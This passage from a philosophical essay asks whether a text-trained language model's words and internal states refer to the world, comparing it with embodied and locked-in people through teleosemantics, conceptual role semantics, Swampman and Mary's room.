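The example also shows that an output can have meaning even if whatever produced it has no representation of what the output is about. Someone who repeats "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means has produced a sentence about a dog, but isn't thinking about dogs. Similarly, a photocopy of a book about birds contains words that refer to birds, but nobody credits the photocopier with a representation of a bird. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true, but leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by it.

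The argument about the three cases ends with a claim about representations, so it requires not only meaningful outputs but also an internal state that stands for water and helps produce what the model writes about it. Externalism could help explain why this state is about water and not XYZ, but only if something else explains why it is a representation at all. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye rightly point out, not every effect represents its cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that the state is a representation because of its history of selection during training.

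### Which of the three refer to water

The table compares what different views require for "water" to refer to water. It covers only reference, not the rest of a word's content.

| What the view requires | Embodied person | Locked-in person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word whose history leads back to water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An English word, produced with sensitivity to grammar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
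| A suitable purpose, which may be the designers' | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A suitable history, and a user who can think | Yes | Yes | Only if it can think |
| A suitable history, and a user who intends to keep the word's reference | Yes | Yes | Only if it can have that intention |
| A sensory detector for water, learned by dealing with it | Yes | Yes | No |

On the first three views, all three refer to water, though perhaps only in the sense in which the photocopied words refer to birds. The fourth view, Chalmers's, would give the model thoughts about water as well as words for it. On the fifth, Kripke's, the answer depends on the model's internal states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the model has no suitable intention, and Ostertag doubts that it has one, so on their views the locked-in person refers to water and the model doesn't. On the last view, Harnad's, the model doesn't refer to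 water, whatever its intentions.

Harnad agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about the model, but for different reasons, and they could disagree about a person born without any senses. Suppose such a person somehow learned English from text and wanted to use "water" as other people do. The person's word could refer to water if reference requires only a suitable history and an intention, but not if it requires a detector learned through the senses, even though the person might sincerely ask what water is like.

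## Whether meaning depends on how a representation arose or on how it is used now

The history of the word "water" may help explain why it refers to water, but not why a state inside a person or a language model is a representation at all. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about this, and the theories disagree about the historical half of premise 6, the claim that how someone acquired a representation doesn't change what it means.

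According to teleosemantics, a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about, so its content depends on its past. According to conceptual role semantics, a state's content is its inferential role, the inferences and uses it enters into now, so states with the same role in two systems have the same content, however each system acquired them.

### The frog and the fly

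Teleosemanticists appeal to the past mainly to explain error. Their standard example is a frog catching flies. Certain cells in the frog's visual system become active when something small and dark moves past, and the frog shoots out its tongue. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog, the same cells become active and the frog snaps at it. It seems natural to say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly, but it is hard to explain what makes this a mistake.

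Suppose that of every 100 times the cells become active, flies cause 95 and pellets cause 5. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the philosopher Fred Dretske held in 1981 that a state carries the information that something is so only if, under certain background conditions, the probability that it is so, given the state, is 1. When the cells are active, the probability of a fly is 0.95, while the probability of "a fly or a pellet" is 1. If the cells represented whatever they carried information about, they would represent "a fly or a pellet", and the frog would never be wrong. Requiring only that a state make something more probable doesn't help, because the activity makes both flies and pellets more probable.

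Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and, in later work, Dretske himself asked instead what the state is for. Frogs have these cells because the cells helped their ancestors catch flies, which, unlike pellets, fed them and so helped them leave more offspring. The function of the cells is therefore to detect flies, just as the function of the heart is to pump blood and not to make the thumping noise it also makes. When the cells respond to a pellet, the error is their failure to perform this function.

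A representation can keep its meaning even if it is usually wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal can benefit from a predator detector that raises many false alarms, because missing a single predator may be fatal. Even if nine alarms in ten are false, each one still represents a predator.

Teleosemantics therefore fits the locked-in person well. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, the stroke doesn't change the fact that a sailor's brain learned to pick out red buoys, so the sailor's representation of red keeps its content even though no light reaches it now.

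The frog example leaves open exactly what the cells represent, because the flies that the frog's ancestors ate were both food and small, dark, moving things. Millikan takes the content to be roughly "frog food", because the snap was worthwhile only if it caught food. Neander takes it to be "something small, dark and moving", because that is all the cells can detect, and she accepts that on this view the cells represented the pellet correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided if a theory of content is meant to help with scientific explanation. But it matters a great deal for language models whether training selects their states for carrying information about the world or only about text, which is a very similar question.

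### Two conditions for a language model

Selection doesn't have to take generations. Learning can also keep some internal states and discard others because of what they do, which is presumably how the sailor came to recognise buoys. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore apply teleosemantics to the training of language models. They argue that an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

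- The state stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, perhaps through a long chain.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information, which gives the state the function of carrying it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet. How people interact with the world shapes what they write, down to the order of their words, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". Text therefore carries information about the world, and a model trained on it inherits indirect links to whatever people write about. People also rely on such links for anything they know only from reading. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models differ substantially from people in depending on such links for everything.

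The second condition is harder, and their most direct argument that models can meet it concerns fine-tuning. Suppose developers want a chatbot to be more accurate. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, and judges mark the more truthful answer in each pair. With one common method, direct preference optimisation, the training software then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this quantity for each pair:

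loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂) ] ).

Here p₁ is the probability the model now gives to the better answer, and q₁ is the probability it gave before fine-tuning. p₂ and q₂ are the corresponding probabilities for the worse answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, the loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes ln 4, σ becomes 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

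Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and the possible answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney". Which answer is right depends on which city is the capital, not on which word usually follows "Australia". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the internal states that help the model answer correctly survive fine-tuning because they carry information about Australia, so carrying it becomes their function. The model doesn't have to be reliable for this to hold. If it still sometimes says "Sydney", it makes an error, as the frog does when it snaps at the pellet. They think training a model to be helpful or harmless has a similar effect, because whether advice helps or harms someone also depends on the world.

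Grindrod, another philosopher, objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about anything, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about anything are separate questions. They argue that many simple animals have states with meaning, while a complex system might do impressive things without any.

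A more serious difficulty is that the world affects the result of the formula only through the judges' choices. If all the judges believed that Sydney was the capital, the same calculation would reward "Sydney". A state that tracked what judges believe would therefore earn at least as much reward as one that tracked the truth. One commenter on the blog post argues that the meaning comes from the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the results. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly conclude that models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by exploiting content that people have already grounded.

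Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this dependence on people explains how a model's states come to have meaning, and doesn't show that the states have none. A child who learns capital cities from a teacher's ticks and crosses is in a similar position. Their reply works best when the people judging the model's answers look things up, because the facts then affect which answer they choose, and is weaker when they go by what sounds right.

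Another commenter asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to an oven's controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide it successfully. A teleosemanticist can probably accept that it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a state can have content without its owner understanding anything, as cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. But on this view, having content is a fairly modest achievement.

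### The objection that training selects only for predicting tokens

Fine-tuning with human judges uses more than written text, so whether text prediction alone can meet the second condition matters more for comparing the three cases. The obvious objection is that it cannot, because training compares the model's predictions only with actual tokens. On this view, training selects internal states for predicting tokens, and their function has nothing to do with the world.

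Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system can perform an ultimate function by performing a more immediate one. Predicting the next token is the immediate function, and describing the world accurately or solving a real problem may be an ultimate one. Similarly, a frog's cells were selected only because they helped frogs survive and reproduce, but they represent flies rather than offspring, because they helped by detecting flies. In the same way, a model's internal state might help to predict tokens by keeping track of what the text is about.

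One reason to expect such states, given by Andreas, is that tracking the situation a text describes is a good way to predict the text. Another is that prediction is closely related to compression. If a model gives the right token a probability of *p*, a program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is 2 bits for 0.25 and 1 bit for 0.5. A better predictor therefore allows a shorter file, and the most efficient way to shorten a text about a structured world is to exploit that world's structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is the model that predicts Othello moves by keeping track of the board.

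They are nevertheless more tentative about text prediction than about fine-tuning. A game has fixed pieces and exact rules, so a model that gets the board wrong soon gets the moves wrong. Most writing is less strict, and they expect prediction alone to produce states about the world only in limited domains. They also suggest that worked examples in a prompt can select suitable patterns of activity for a task without changing the model's parameters. This selection seems weaker, because the model doesn't retain the result after the conversation ends.

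Another reason for caution is that text can be false. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't, but a predictor that reproduces their claim will predict their writing better than one that corrects it. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets goes hungry, but training doesn't penalize a predictor for repeating a popular mistake. This doesn't show that the predictor's states are only about text, since the best predictor might track both the facts and people's mistakes about them. But training rewards states about the facts only when the facts affect the text.

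### Why senses and a body are not enough

If the two conditions are right, senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer. A model trained on camera images could learn patterns among pixels without representing anything beyond them, just as a model trained on text could with tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that the states of CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with their captions, refer to the things in the pictures, because its training rewarded only matching.

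This seems hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello. If tracking the board helps a model predict moves, tracking which pictures contain dogs should help a system match those pictures with captions about dogs. They could respond that matching requires only superficial features, but that would be a claim about what CLIP learned, not about its training objective.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a body that adds nothing is SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks an instruction into steps for a separate controller to carry out. Developers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the model's states have the same functions as before. Coelho Mollo and Millière think newer robot models that learn from images, language and movement together are different. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot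 act successfully. The locked-in sailor learned in a similar way, by pulling on ropes.

### Content as inferential role

A defender of premise 6 needs a theory of meaning that doesn't appeal to the past, and we can see how one might work from the word "and". If you believe that it is raining and you believe that it is cold, you can infer "it is raining and it is cold", and from that sentence you can infer either part. Anyone who is ready to reason this way with a word means *and* by it, whether they learned it as a toddler or from a logic textbook.

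Conceptual role semantics extends this idea to concepts in general. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend it for language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that Bender and Koller's octopus test wrongly assumes that reference determines meaning. The term "perpetual motion machine", for example, has a meaning we can reason with, although no such machine exists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts their view among the main replies to sceptics. It mentions the concepts of justice, prime numbers and quarks, none of which perception grounds directly. The content of such concepts may lie largely in their relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

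Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell whether a system has meanings from its architecture, training data or training objective. One has to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Critics therefore can't infer that a model lacks meanings from the fact that it only learned to predict text. Defenders need more evidence than good answers, as Block's lookup machine showed. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

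An old objection to this theory comes from holism, the idea that a concept's role includes all its connections. Suppose Tom thinks whales are fish and infers that they have gills, while a marine biologist infers that they breathe air. If a concept's content is its whole role, Tom and the biologist have different concepts of a whale, and of fish and gills too, so they aren't really disagreeing. Tom couldn't discover that he had been wrong about whales, because changing his mind would change what he meant.

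One reply is that only certain central inferences count, but philosophers have never agreed on which ones. Another is that Tom and the biologist have similar concepts, not identical ones. A third is that a concept's role consists of the inferences people ought to make, as judged by the other speakers who correct them. Robert Brandom has developed a theory of this kind. On this theory, Tom can be wrong, but what he means depends on other people as well as on how his own mind works.

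Holism is less of a problem for comparing the three cases than for comparing real models with people, because we have stipulated that the model writes exactly what the locked-in person would write, including mistakes about whales. Their internal states might still differ, but the inferences they express in text will not. A real model differs from any particular person on many points, so a strict holist would have to say that the two share no concepts, and would have to say the same about any two people.

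### How far the role extends

The other common objection is that inferential roles don't connect concepts with the world. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences about "water", yet it is hard to deny that they refer to different liquids. In 1986 Block proposed a two-part theory of meaning, in which inferential role supplies one part and something else fixes reference. This answers the objection, but it means that two concepts with the same role are only guaranteed to share one part of their meaning.

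Role theorists can also include more than inferences between sentences in a word's role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference has to connect language with the world. When someone points and says "this is a cat", the sentence links a perceptual experience with the word, and the word can lead to action, such as putting the cat out. If these links are part of the role, knowing that cats are mammals and that mammals are animals isn't enough to have the whole concept of a cat.

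This choice is similar to the one about what counts as the same use of a world model. The locked-in person and the model can share a role that covers only language, but not one that also covers perception and action, because only the person has kept the capacity to recognise a cat and put it outside.

Some philosophers extend the role further, to include the things that speakers deal with. "Water" then has different roles on Earth and Twin Earth, because speakers there drink different liquids. This solves the Twin Earth problem, but the role now depends partly on things outside the system, so comparing two systems' internal states alone can't establish that their roles are the same.

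### Søgaard's map of the positions

Conceptual role semantics is sometimes presented as the view that language models have meaning without reference. Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that they can have both. He sorts the debate by whether a view grants models inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text), whether it grants them reference, and what it thinks the reference comes from. He finds five established positions and adds his own:

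| Do language models grasp inferential relations? | Do they have reference? | Defended by |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Yes | Yes, through their world models | Søgaard in earlier work |
| Yes | Yes, through chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Yes | Only chatbots trained on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière in 2023 |
| Yes | Yes, through both world models and external links | Søgaard |

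The second-to-last row describes the first version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, but they have since argued that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Søgaard also suspects that the first two positions differ mainly in how they use the word "syntax", because models clearly generalise to inferences they can't have memorised.

Søgaard's case for reference through world models starts from programs that match words across two languages without any translated sentences. He argues that this matching would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax and inferential relations, so they must also have learned something about what the words stand for. He calls this weak reference, meaning reference to things as some other system represents them, in contrast to strong reference to the world itself.

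The argument has a gap, because a program could match words in two languages by their inferential relations alone if those relations are similar. For example, "dog" is closely connected with "bark" and "animal" in English, much as "Hund" is with "bellen" and "Tier" in German. Søgaard also appeals to matches between text and images, which would be better evidence, but work by Koepke and colleagues suggests that text and image models agree on broad categories much more than on details.

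Søgaard has a better argument, based on how representations are used. Newman showed that a structural match can be trivial, so Søgaard turns to Nicholas Shea's theory, in which a match gives a system's states content only if it helps directly explain why the system succeeds. Language models use the distances between their vectors to draw inferences and analogies, and several studies have found that models perform better when the structure of their vectors is closer to that of other languages or of databases of facts. This suggests that the match contributes to their performance. Frances Egan has objected that whether an explanation counts as direct seems to depend partly on what we find simple.

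Even if Søgaard is right, history still plays some part in the account. In Shea's theory, what counts as success depends on what evolution or learning shaped the system to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Shea to support their view that a system with no past has no content.

Søgaard also argues that history alone can't account for meaning. Suppose two models learn from the same text but start with different random parameters. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the connection between slamming and doors, and the other on a connection between Benny and doors. Their training texts have the same history, yet the first model seems to have understood more. This is a problem for the view that chains of communication are enough for meaning. A teleosemanticist can explain the difference, because training has kept different internal states in the two models.

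### Swampman

The two theories differ most clearly in the case of a being with no past. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, moves into his house and writes philosophy, and nobody notices the change.

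Davidson held that Swampman doesn't mean anything by its words. It can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and it can't mean *house* by "house", because it never learned the word. Davidson's argument was about learning from experience, not natural selection, but teleosemantics implies the same conclusion. No process selected any of Swampman's states for anything, so none has the function of carrying information. Conceptual role semantics, however, implies that Swampman's thoughts have the same content as Davidson's, or at least the same role-dependent content.

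Both conclusions are hard to accept. A teleosemanticist has to say that Swampman dodges a car without representing it, and writes down 56 as the answer to 7 × 8 without thinking about numbers. A role theorist has to explain how Swampman could be thinking about Davidson's mother when nothing has ever connected him with her. If Swampman's thought has the same role as Davidson's but doesn't refer to her, then meaning depends on more than role.

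Davidson compared the Swampman case to sunburn. Two people could have identical skin damage, but it is sunburn only if the sun caused it. So we sometimes classify a present condition by its cause. Millikan and Neander argued that teleosemantics is a theory of what representations actually are, so intuitions about an imaginary creature count for little against it. That is reasonable if selection explains why representations work, but people who find Swampman persuasive doubt that it does.

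Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a version of this thought experiment for language models. Developers train one model normally, then set another model's parameters at random before giving it any text. By coincidence, the two models' parameters match exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the second model's states refer to nothing, because there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others mistaken. They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions.

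A model is extremely unlikely to get the right parameter values by chance. If it has 10¹¹ parameters of 16 bits each, the chance of setting every bit correctly at random is one in 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion. Søgaard describes a more realistic case. Suppose a model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning leaves its parameters unchanged. Call it A before fine-tuning and B afterwards. Anyone who thinks that only fine-tuned models refer has to say that B refers and A doesn't, although they are identical. If people then upload both and copy them repeatedly, the internet will contain thousands of identical files. The view then implies that only some of these files produce words that refer, which Søgaard finds absurd.

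Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical models can differ in this way. They can soften the result by allowing that text prediction has already given A some content. They could also compare the files to two identical banknotes, one issued by the central bank and one forged. The comparison shows that a difference in history can matter even when no inspection would reveal it, but it doesn't show that meaning works like money. A banknote's source matters because central banks have to control the money supply. It is much less clear what saying that only some of the identical files refer would help anyone predict or explain.

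### A locked-in sailor and a duplicate trained on text

Unlike Swampman, a text-trained model has a history, though it is the wrong one or at least a different one. To test premise 6, we therefore need a duplicate that has learned, but only from text. Suppose engineers build an artificial brain with the same parts and possible connections as a human one. They train it on text alone, and by an enormous coincidence it ends up in exactly the same state as the brain of a locked-in sailor. From then on, both receive the same messages and send the same replies.

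Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the closest published case, which they call Lucky Pre-Training. One model is trained on text prediction and then fine-tuned. Another is trained only on text prediction but happens to end up with the same parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model's states have only the reference that text prediction gave them, so states that refer to something because of fine-tuning in the first model refer to nothing in the second.

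By the same reasoning, teleosemantics gives different answers for different states of the sailor's duplicate. The sailor formed the belief that the Moon causes the tides by reading and by watching the sea, and the duplicate's training produced the same state from text about tides. If text prediction can select states for carrying information about tides, then both beliefs are about tides, because their different histories both trace back to the tides.

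The sailor also remembers the burnt coffee in a childhood kitchen. If a friend asks about it, the duplicate gives the same answer as the sailor. But nothing connects the duplicate's state with that kitchen, so training can't have selected the state for carrying information about the kitchen. According to teleosemantics, the state isn't about the kitchen at all, so it isn't a memory of it. This would change if the training text had included the sailor's letters about the kitchen, because the duplicate would then have an indirect link to it. The duplicate would still be wrong to say "I grew up there".

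Because the duplicate's brain is in the same state as the sailor's, it contains everything the sailor would need to recognise a red buoy if someone restored their vision. If the engineers connected working eyes to it in the right way, the duplicate would pick out the red buoy at the first attempt. But teleosemantics implies that the part of the brain it would use has no visual content, because training on text never selected that part for recognising anything. The oddest consequence is that a teleosemanticist has to say the duplicate picks out the buoy without representing it as red, and starts to represent red only after it has learned from some successes.

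Conceptual role semantics gives the duplicate's thoughts about tides, the kitchen and the buoy the same content as the sailor's, if their role depends only on how the states work. But the sailor's answer about the kitchen is true and the duplicate's isn't. A role theorist can partly explain this, because "I" refers to whoever uses it, so two people can think "I am hungry" with the same role while only one of them is hungry. That doesn't account for the name of the sailor's mother. If her name never appeared in the training text, only coincidence connects the duplicate with her.

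| | Teleosemantics | Conceptual role semantics, with the role inside the system |
|---|---|---|
| Swampman's thoughts | No content | Same content as Davidson's |
| Duplicate's belief about tides | About tides, if text prediction can select for that | Same content as the sailor's |
| Duplicate's "memory" of the kitchen | Not about the kitchen | Same content, but false |
| Duplicate's unused ability to recognise red | No visual content yet | Same content as the sailor's |
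| What one has to accept | Systems that work identically can differ in content | Something besides role must fix what names and memories refer to |

Søgaard's combined view seems to avoid some of these problems. He suggests that world models naturally fix some concepts, such as colours, while chains of communication fix others, such as proper names. The duplicate would then share the sailor's concept of red, but not the sailor's reference to their mother. Many people would probably agree. But the view doesn't explain why the two kinds of concept work so differently, or how to treat "water", which has both a place in a world model and a history.

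In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should separate real content from mere correlation, explain how errors are possible, identify which internal states have the content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states. A representation's current role is clearly more useful than its origin for making such predictions. Predicting what the duplicate will write after a change to its brain doesn't require knowing where the brain came from. Error is harder to explain without some standard outside the system's current behaviour. Selection could plausibly supply that standard, and so could correction by other speakers.

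The historical half of premise 6 is therefore too strong as a general claim. A system's past affects at least which particular people, places and events its states are about, and even a role theorist needs something beyond role to explain this. The claim holds up better for general knowledge, such as knowledge of tides. According to teleosemantics, states that arose in different ways can refer to the same thing, as long as each was selected for carrying information about that thing. It is still uncertain whether text prediction selects states in this way outside simple games.

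We can't conclude more than this about a real text-trained model from the duplicate, because the duplicate resembles the sailor much more closely than it would need to in order to produce the same text. For example, it can also recognise a buoy.

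## What sensory experience adds to a concept

Suppose the locked-in person and the language model both write that ripe tomatoes are red, but only the person has seen one. According to the second half of premise 6, this difference in experience doesn't affect what "red" means when either of them uses it. The claim is easiest to doubt for sensory concepts such as red, loud and painful. Many philosophers think nobody can fully possess these concepts without the relevant experience.

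### Mary in the black-and-white room

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known thought experiment about what sensory experience adds in 1982. In it, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies the outside world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and call them "red", from the wavelengths that reach the eye to the movements of the vocal cords. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time.

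Jackson thought it obvious that Mary would learn something. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information isn't physical, so physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. In a survey cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82% of respondents likewise said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. Knut Nordby, a specialist in colour vision who saw no colours himself, was a real counterpart to Mary.

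For comparing the three cases, whether Mary's word "red" changes its meaning when she leaves her room matters more than whether physicalism is true. The text-trained model resembles Mary in her room but lacks even her experience of shapes and shades of grey. The locked-in person resembles a Mary who returned to the room after decades outside.

### A fact, an ability or a concept

On Jackson's original account, Mary learns a new fact about what seeing red is like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* records that he later retracted the argument, but other philosophers still defend it. On this account, before Mary saw red, she could use the word "red" to refer to the same colour as everyone else, and even to the experience that tomatoes cause in people. But she didn't know what that experience was like, so she only partly understood what others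 meant when they talked about it.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains only abilities when she first sees red. She can now recognise red things by looking, remember how they looked and imagine others. These abilities are know-how, like knowing how to swim, and Lewis thought they explained her progress without any non-physical facts. If he was right, she learns nothing new about red itself, so the word "red" presumably meant the same to her before she saw the colour.

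Two cases give good reason to doubt that the abilities are all she gains. The philosopher Earl Conee imagined Martha, who is very good at picturing a shade between two others. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she has seen. She can now imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't know what seeing it is like. Conversely, someone who can't imagine colours at all would still know what seeing green is like while staring at a lawn.

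*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that Mary can imagine and recognise red *because* she has learned what it is like, so that knowledge can't consist of those abilities.

Many physicalists say that Mary gets a new concept of a fact she already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the idea with John, who is in Amsterdam. He knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. When he finds out that he is in Amsterdam, he learns a new way to think of a fact he already knew. Similarly, Mary always knew that tomatoes cause experiences of red. Once she sees red, she also knows it through a phenomenal concept, which is a concept of an experience that people can normally get only by having that experience.

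This account counts most directly against premise 6. Mary's earlier and later words refer to the same thing, but content includes how a representation presents its object, and that has changed. If the text-trained model has a concept of red at all, it has only the kind Mary had in her room, while the locked-in person has both that kind and the kind Mary gained by seeing red.

### Whether Mary had the concept all along

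Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, denies that Mary needs a new concept. He distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the collection of beliefs someone associates with it. Putnam couldn't tell beeches from elms, but he could believe that there were elms in the park. He therefore had the concept of an elm, but only a poor conception of elms. Ball thinks Mary is in the same position with red, and that she can get the concept by deferring to other speakers, as Burge's patient does with the word "arthritis".

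Ball has three main arguments for this:

- After her release, Mary can truly say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." This seems to require that her wondering and her knowledge involve the same concept. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, but someone who had only the concept Hesperus can't later say truly, "I used to wonder whether Phosphorus is bright."
- In her room, Mary can agree with a sighted friend that ripe tomatoes typically cause experiences of red. If the two had different concepts, they wouldn't share this belief.
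- If Mary gained a new concept, she would also gain a huge number of new beliefs involving it. She would have to learn, for example, that what it's like to see red is not a number, which would hardly surprise her.

In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Alter replies that even if Mary can get the concept from her community, Jackson's argument needs only minor changes. The modified argument would be about mastery of the concept, which Mary lacks until she sees red. Ball's *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* argues that this appeal to mastery fails.

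In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers distinguishes the concept that "red" expresses in the public phrase "red experience" from other concepts of the same experienced quality. This suggests a possible compromise, in which Mary shares the public concept with everyone else but lacks one that depends on experience. Ball objects that anyone with this further concept could introduce a word for it, such as "red-p", and that others, including Mary, could then learn the word and defer to its inventor about its meaning. This shows that Mary could borrow the word, but it is less clear that she would then be thinking about red in the way its inventor does.

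| What Mary gains | Defended by | Whether her earlier "red" meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a new fact | Jackson in 1982 | Same reference, but she grasped it incompletely |
| Abilities to recognise, remember and imagine | Lewis and Nemirow | Yes |
| A new concept of a known fact | Many physicalists | Same reference, different content |
| A richer conception, with the same concept | Ball | Yes |

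Even Ball accepts that Mary's conception of red was impoverished while she was in her room, since she had no images or memories of the colour. So premise 6 is plausible for "red" if speakers can share a word's meaning by deferring to others, but much less plausible if the meaning includes how each speaker understands the colour.

### Relating words and applying them

The philosopher Diego Marconi divided knowledge of a word's meaning into two kinds of competence, a distinction that helps describe what Mary lacks. Inferential competence is the ability to relate words to other words, for example by defining or paraphrasing them, or by drawing conclusions from sentences that contain them. Referential competence is the ability to apply words to things, for example by naming what one sees or fetching what someone asks for.

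A person can know facts about a kind of thing without being able to recognize it, or the reverse. Someone who has read about chanterelles may know that they are edible fungi and that cooks prize them, but be unable to pick one out of a basket of mushrooms. A small child who goes foraging with a grandparent may pick out every chanterelle without knowing that they are fungi, or even that people eat them.

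Mary has as much inferential competence with "red" as anyone could have, but she can't apply the word to things by looking. The text-trained model is in a similar position, except that it can't see at all. The locked-in person has kept both kinds of competence but can exercise only the inferential kind, because only text reaches them.

### Whether thinking requires the senses

If the model lacked only the ability to recognise colours, it might still think about most things as people do. But some philosophers hold that a being without senses couldn't think at all. Chalmers traces this idea to Aristotle, who said the soul never thinks without an image, and to Aquinas and Hume. Critics of language models who appeal to symbol grounding often rely on a version of it.

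Chalmers calls the claim that thought requires sensory capacities the sense-thought thesis, and he distinguishes two forms of it. According to the past-directed form, a being that thinks must have been able to sense at the time of thinking or earlier. According to the present-directed form, it must have sensory or "quasi-sensory" capacities while it is thinking. Quasi-sensory capacities, such as visual imagery, usually come from the senses but can remain after the senses are lost.

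The table shows how the two forms classify the cases if reading text doesn't count as sensing. One case is the imaginary duplicate that learned only from text but ended up in the same state as a locked-in sailor's brain.

| | Past-directed form | Present-directed form |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied person | Allows thought | Allows thought |
| Locked-in person | Allows thought, because of past sensing | Allows thought if imagery or something similar survives |
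| Text-trained model | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| Sailor's duplicate | Rules it out | Allows thought, because it has the sailor's capacity for imagery |

The two forms differ only in what they imply about the duplicate. Chalmers discusses a similar case from the philosopher Peter Unger, in which a being that has never had senses comes into existence in exactly the same state as a thinker who has lost them. Those who believe such a being can think have reason to prefer the present-directed form.

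Whether thinking requires sensing depends partly on what counts as sensing. Chalmers finds three strands in the ordinary notion: input from the outside world, sensory experience, and analogue or picture-like representation. To give the thesis its best chance, he counts any one of these as sensing. A language model's text input then counts as a sense too, so neither form of the thesis rules out thought in the model. To rule it out, a defender of the thesis has to insist on experience or on picture-like representation, and then explain why thinking needs that in particular.

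### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers rejects both forms because he thinks his pure thinker, which has never had senses or imagery, is possible. Avicenna described a similar case in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his sight covered and his limbs held apart so that they couldn't touch. Avicenna had no doubt that the man would affirm his own existence. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using.

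Chalmers argues that it is possible for a being, including a machine, to think without senses. We can apparently conceive of a program that has no senses but proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and he argues that we should accept what we can conceive as possible unless we find a reason not to. He still considers it very likely that a person with no working senses since birth would never develop the ability to think, at least with present medicine.

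Thinking might turn out to have a hidden essence, as water did with H₂O. Scientists might discover that all human thinking depends on a process that requires the senses. A machine without this process would then only be "schminking", as Chalmers puts it, rather than thinking. He doubts that our concept of thinking is so closely tied to human beings, and adds that a machine that schminks would in many ways be on a par with a person who thinks.

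Other possible reasons come from theories that connect thought with the senses, the environment, the body or action. Chalmers distinguishes a weak version of each theory, on which *some* thought depends on these things, from a strong version, on which *all* thought does. He finds the weak versions plausible, but only the strong versions would rule out pure thinkers, and he thinks the evidence doesn't support those. He describes his case as a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument, and an opponent could still hope for a new discovery about thinking.

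Chalmers uses "pure thinker/talker" to mean a pure thinker that also exchanges text, and considers it the closest counterpart to a language model. It helps him work out what a lack of senses alone would prevent.

### Two tiers of content

A pure thinker/talker could learn many concepts from text, including concepts of particular people and of water, but Chalmers thinks it would lack others or possess them only in part:

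- **Colours, sounds and pain.** It could use "red", "loud" and "painful" knowledgeably in conversation, but only through deference or through knowledge of how colours, sounds and sensations are related to one another.
- **Bodily action.** It couldn't fully grasp walking, dancing or singing, or know how to ride a bicycle, though it might have a theoretical understanding of such actions.
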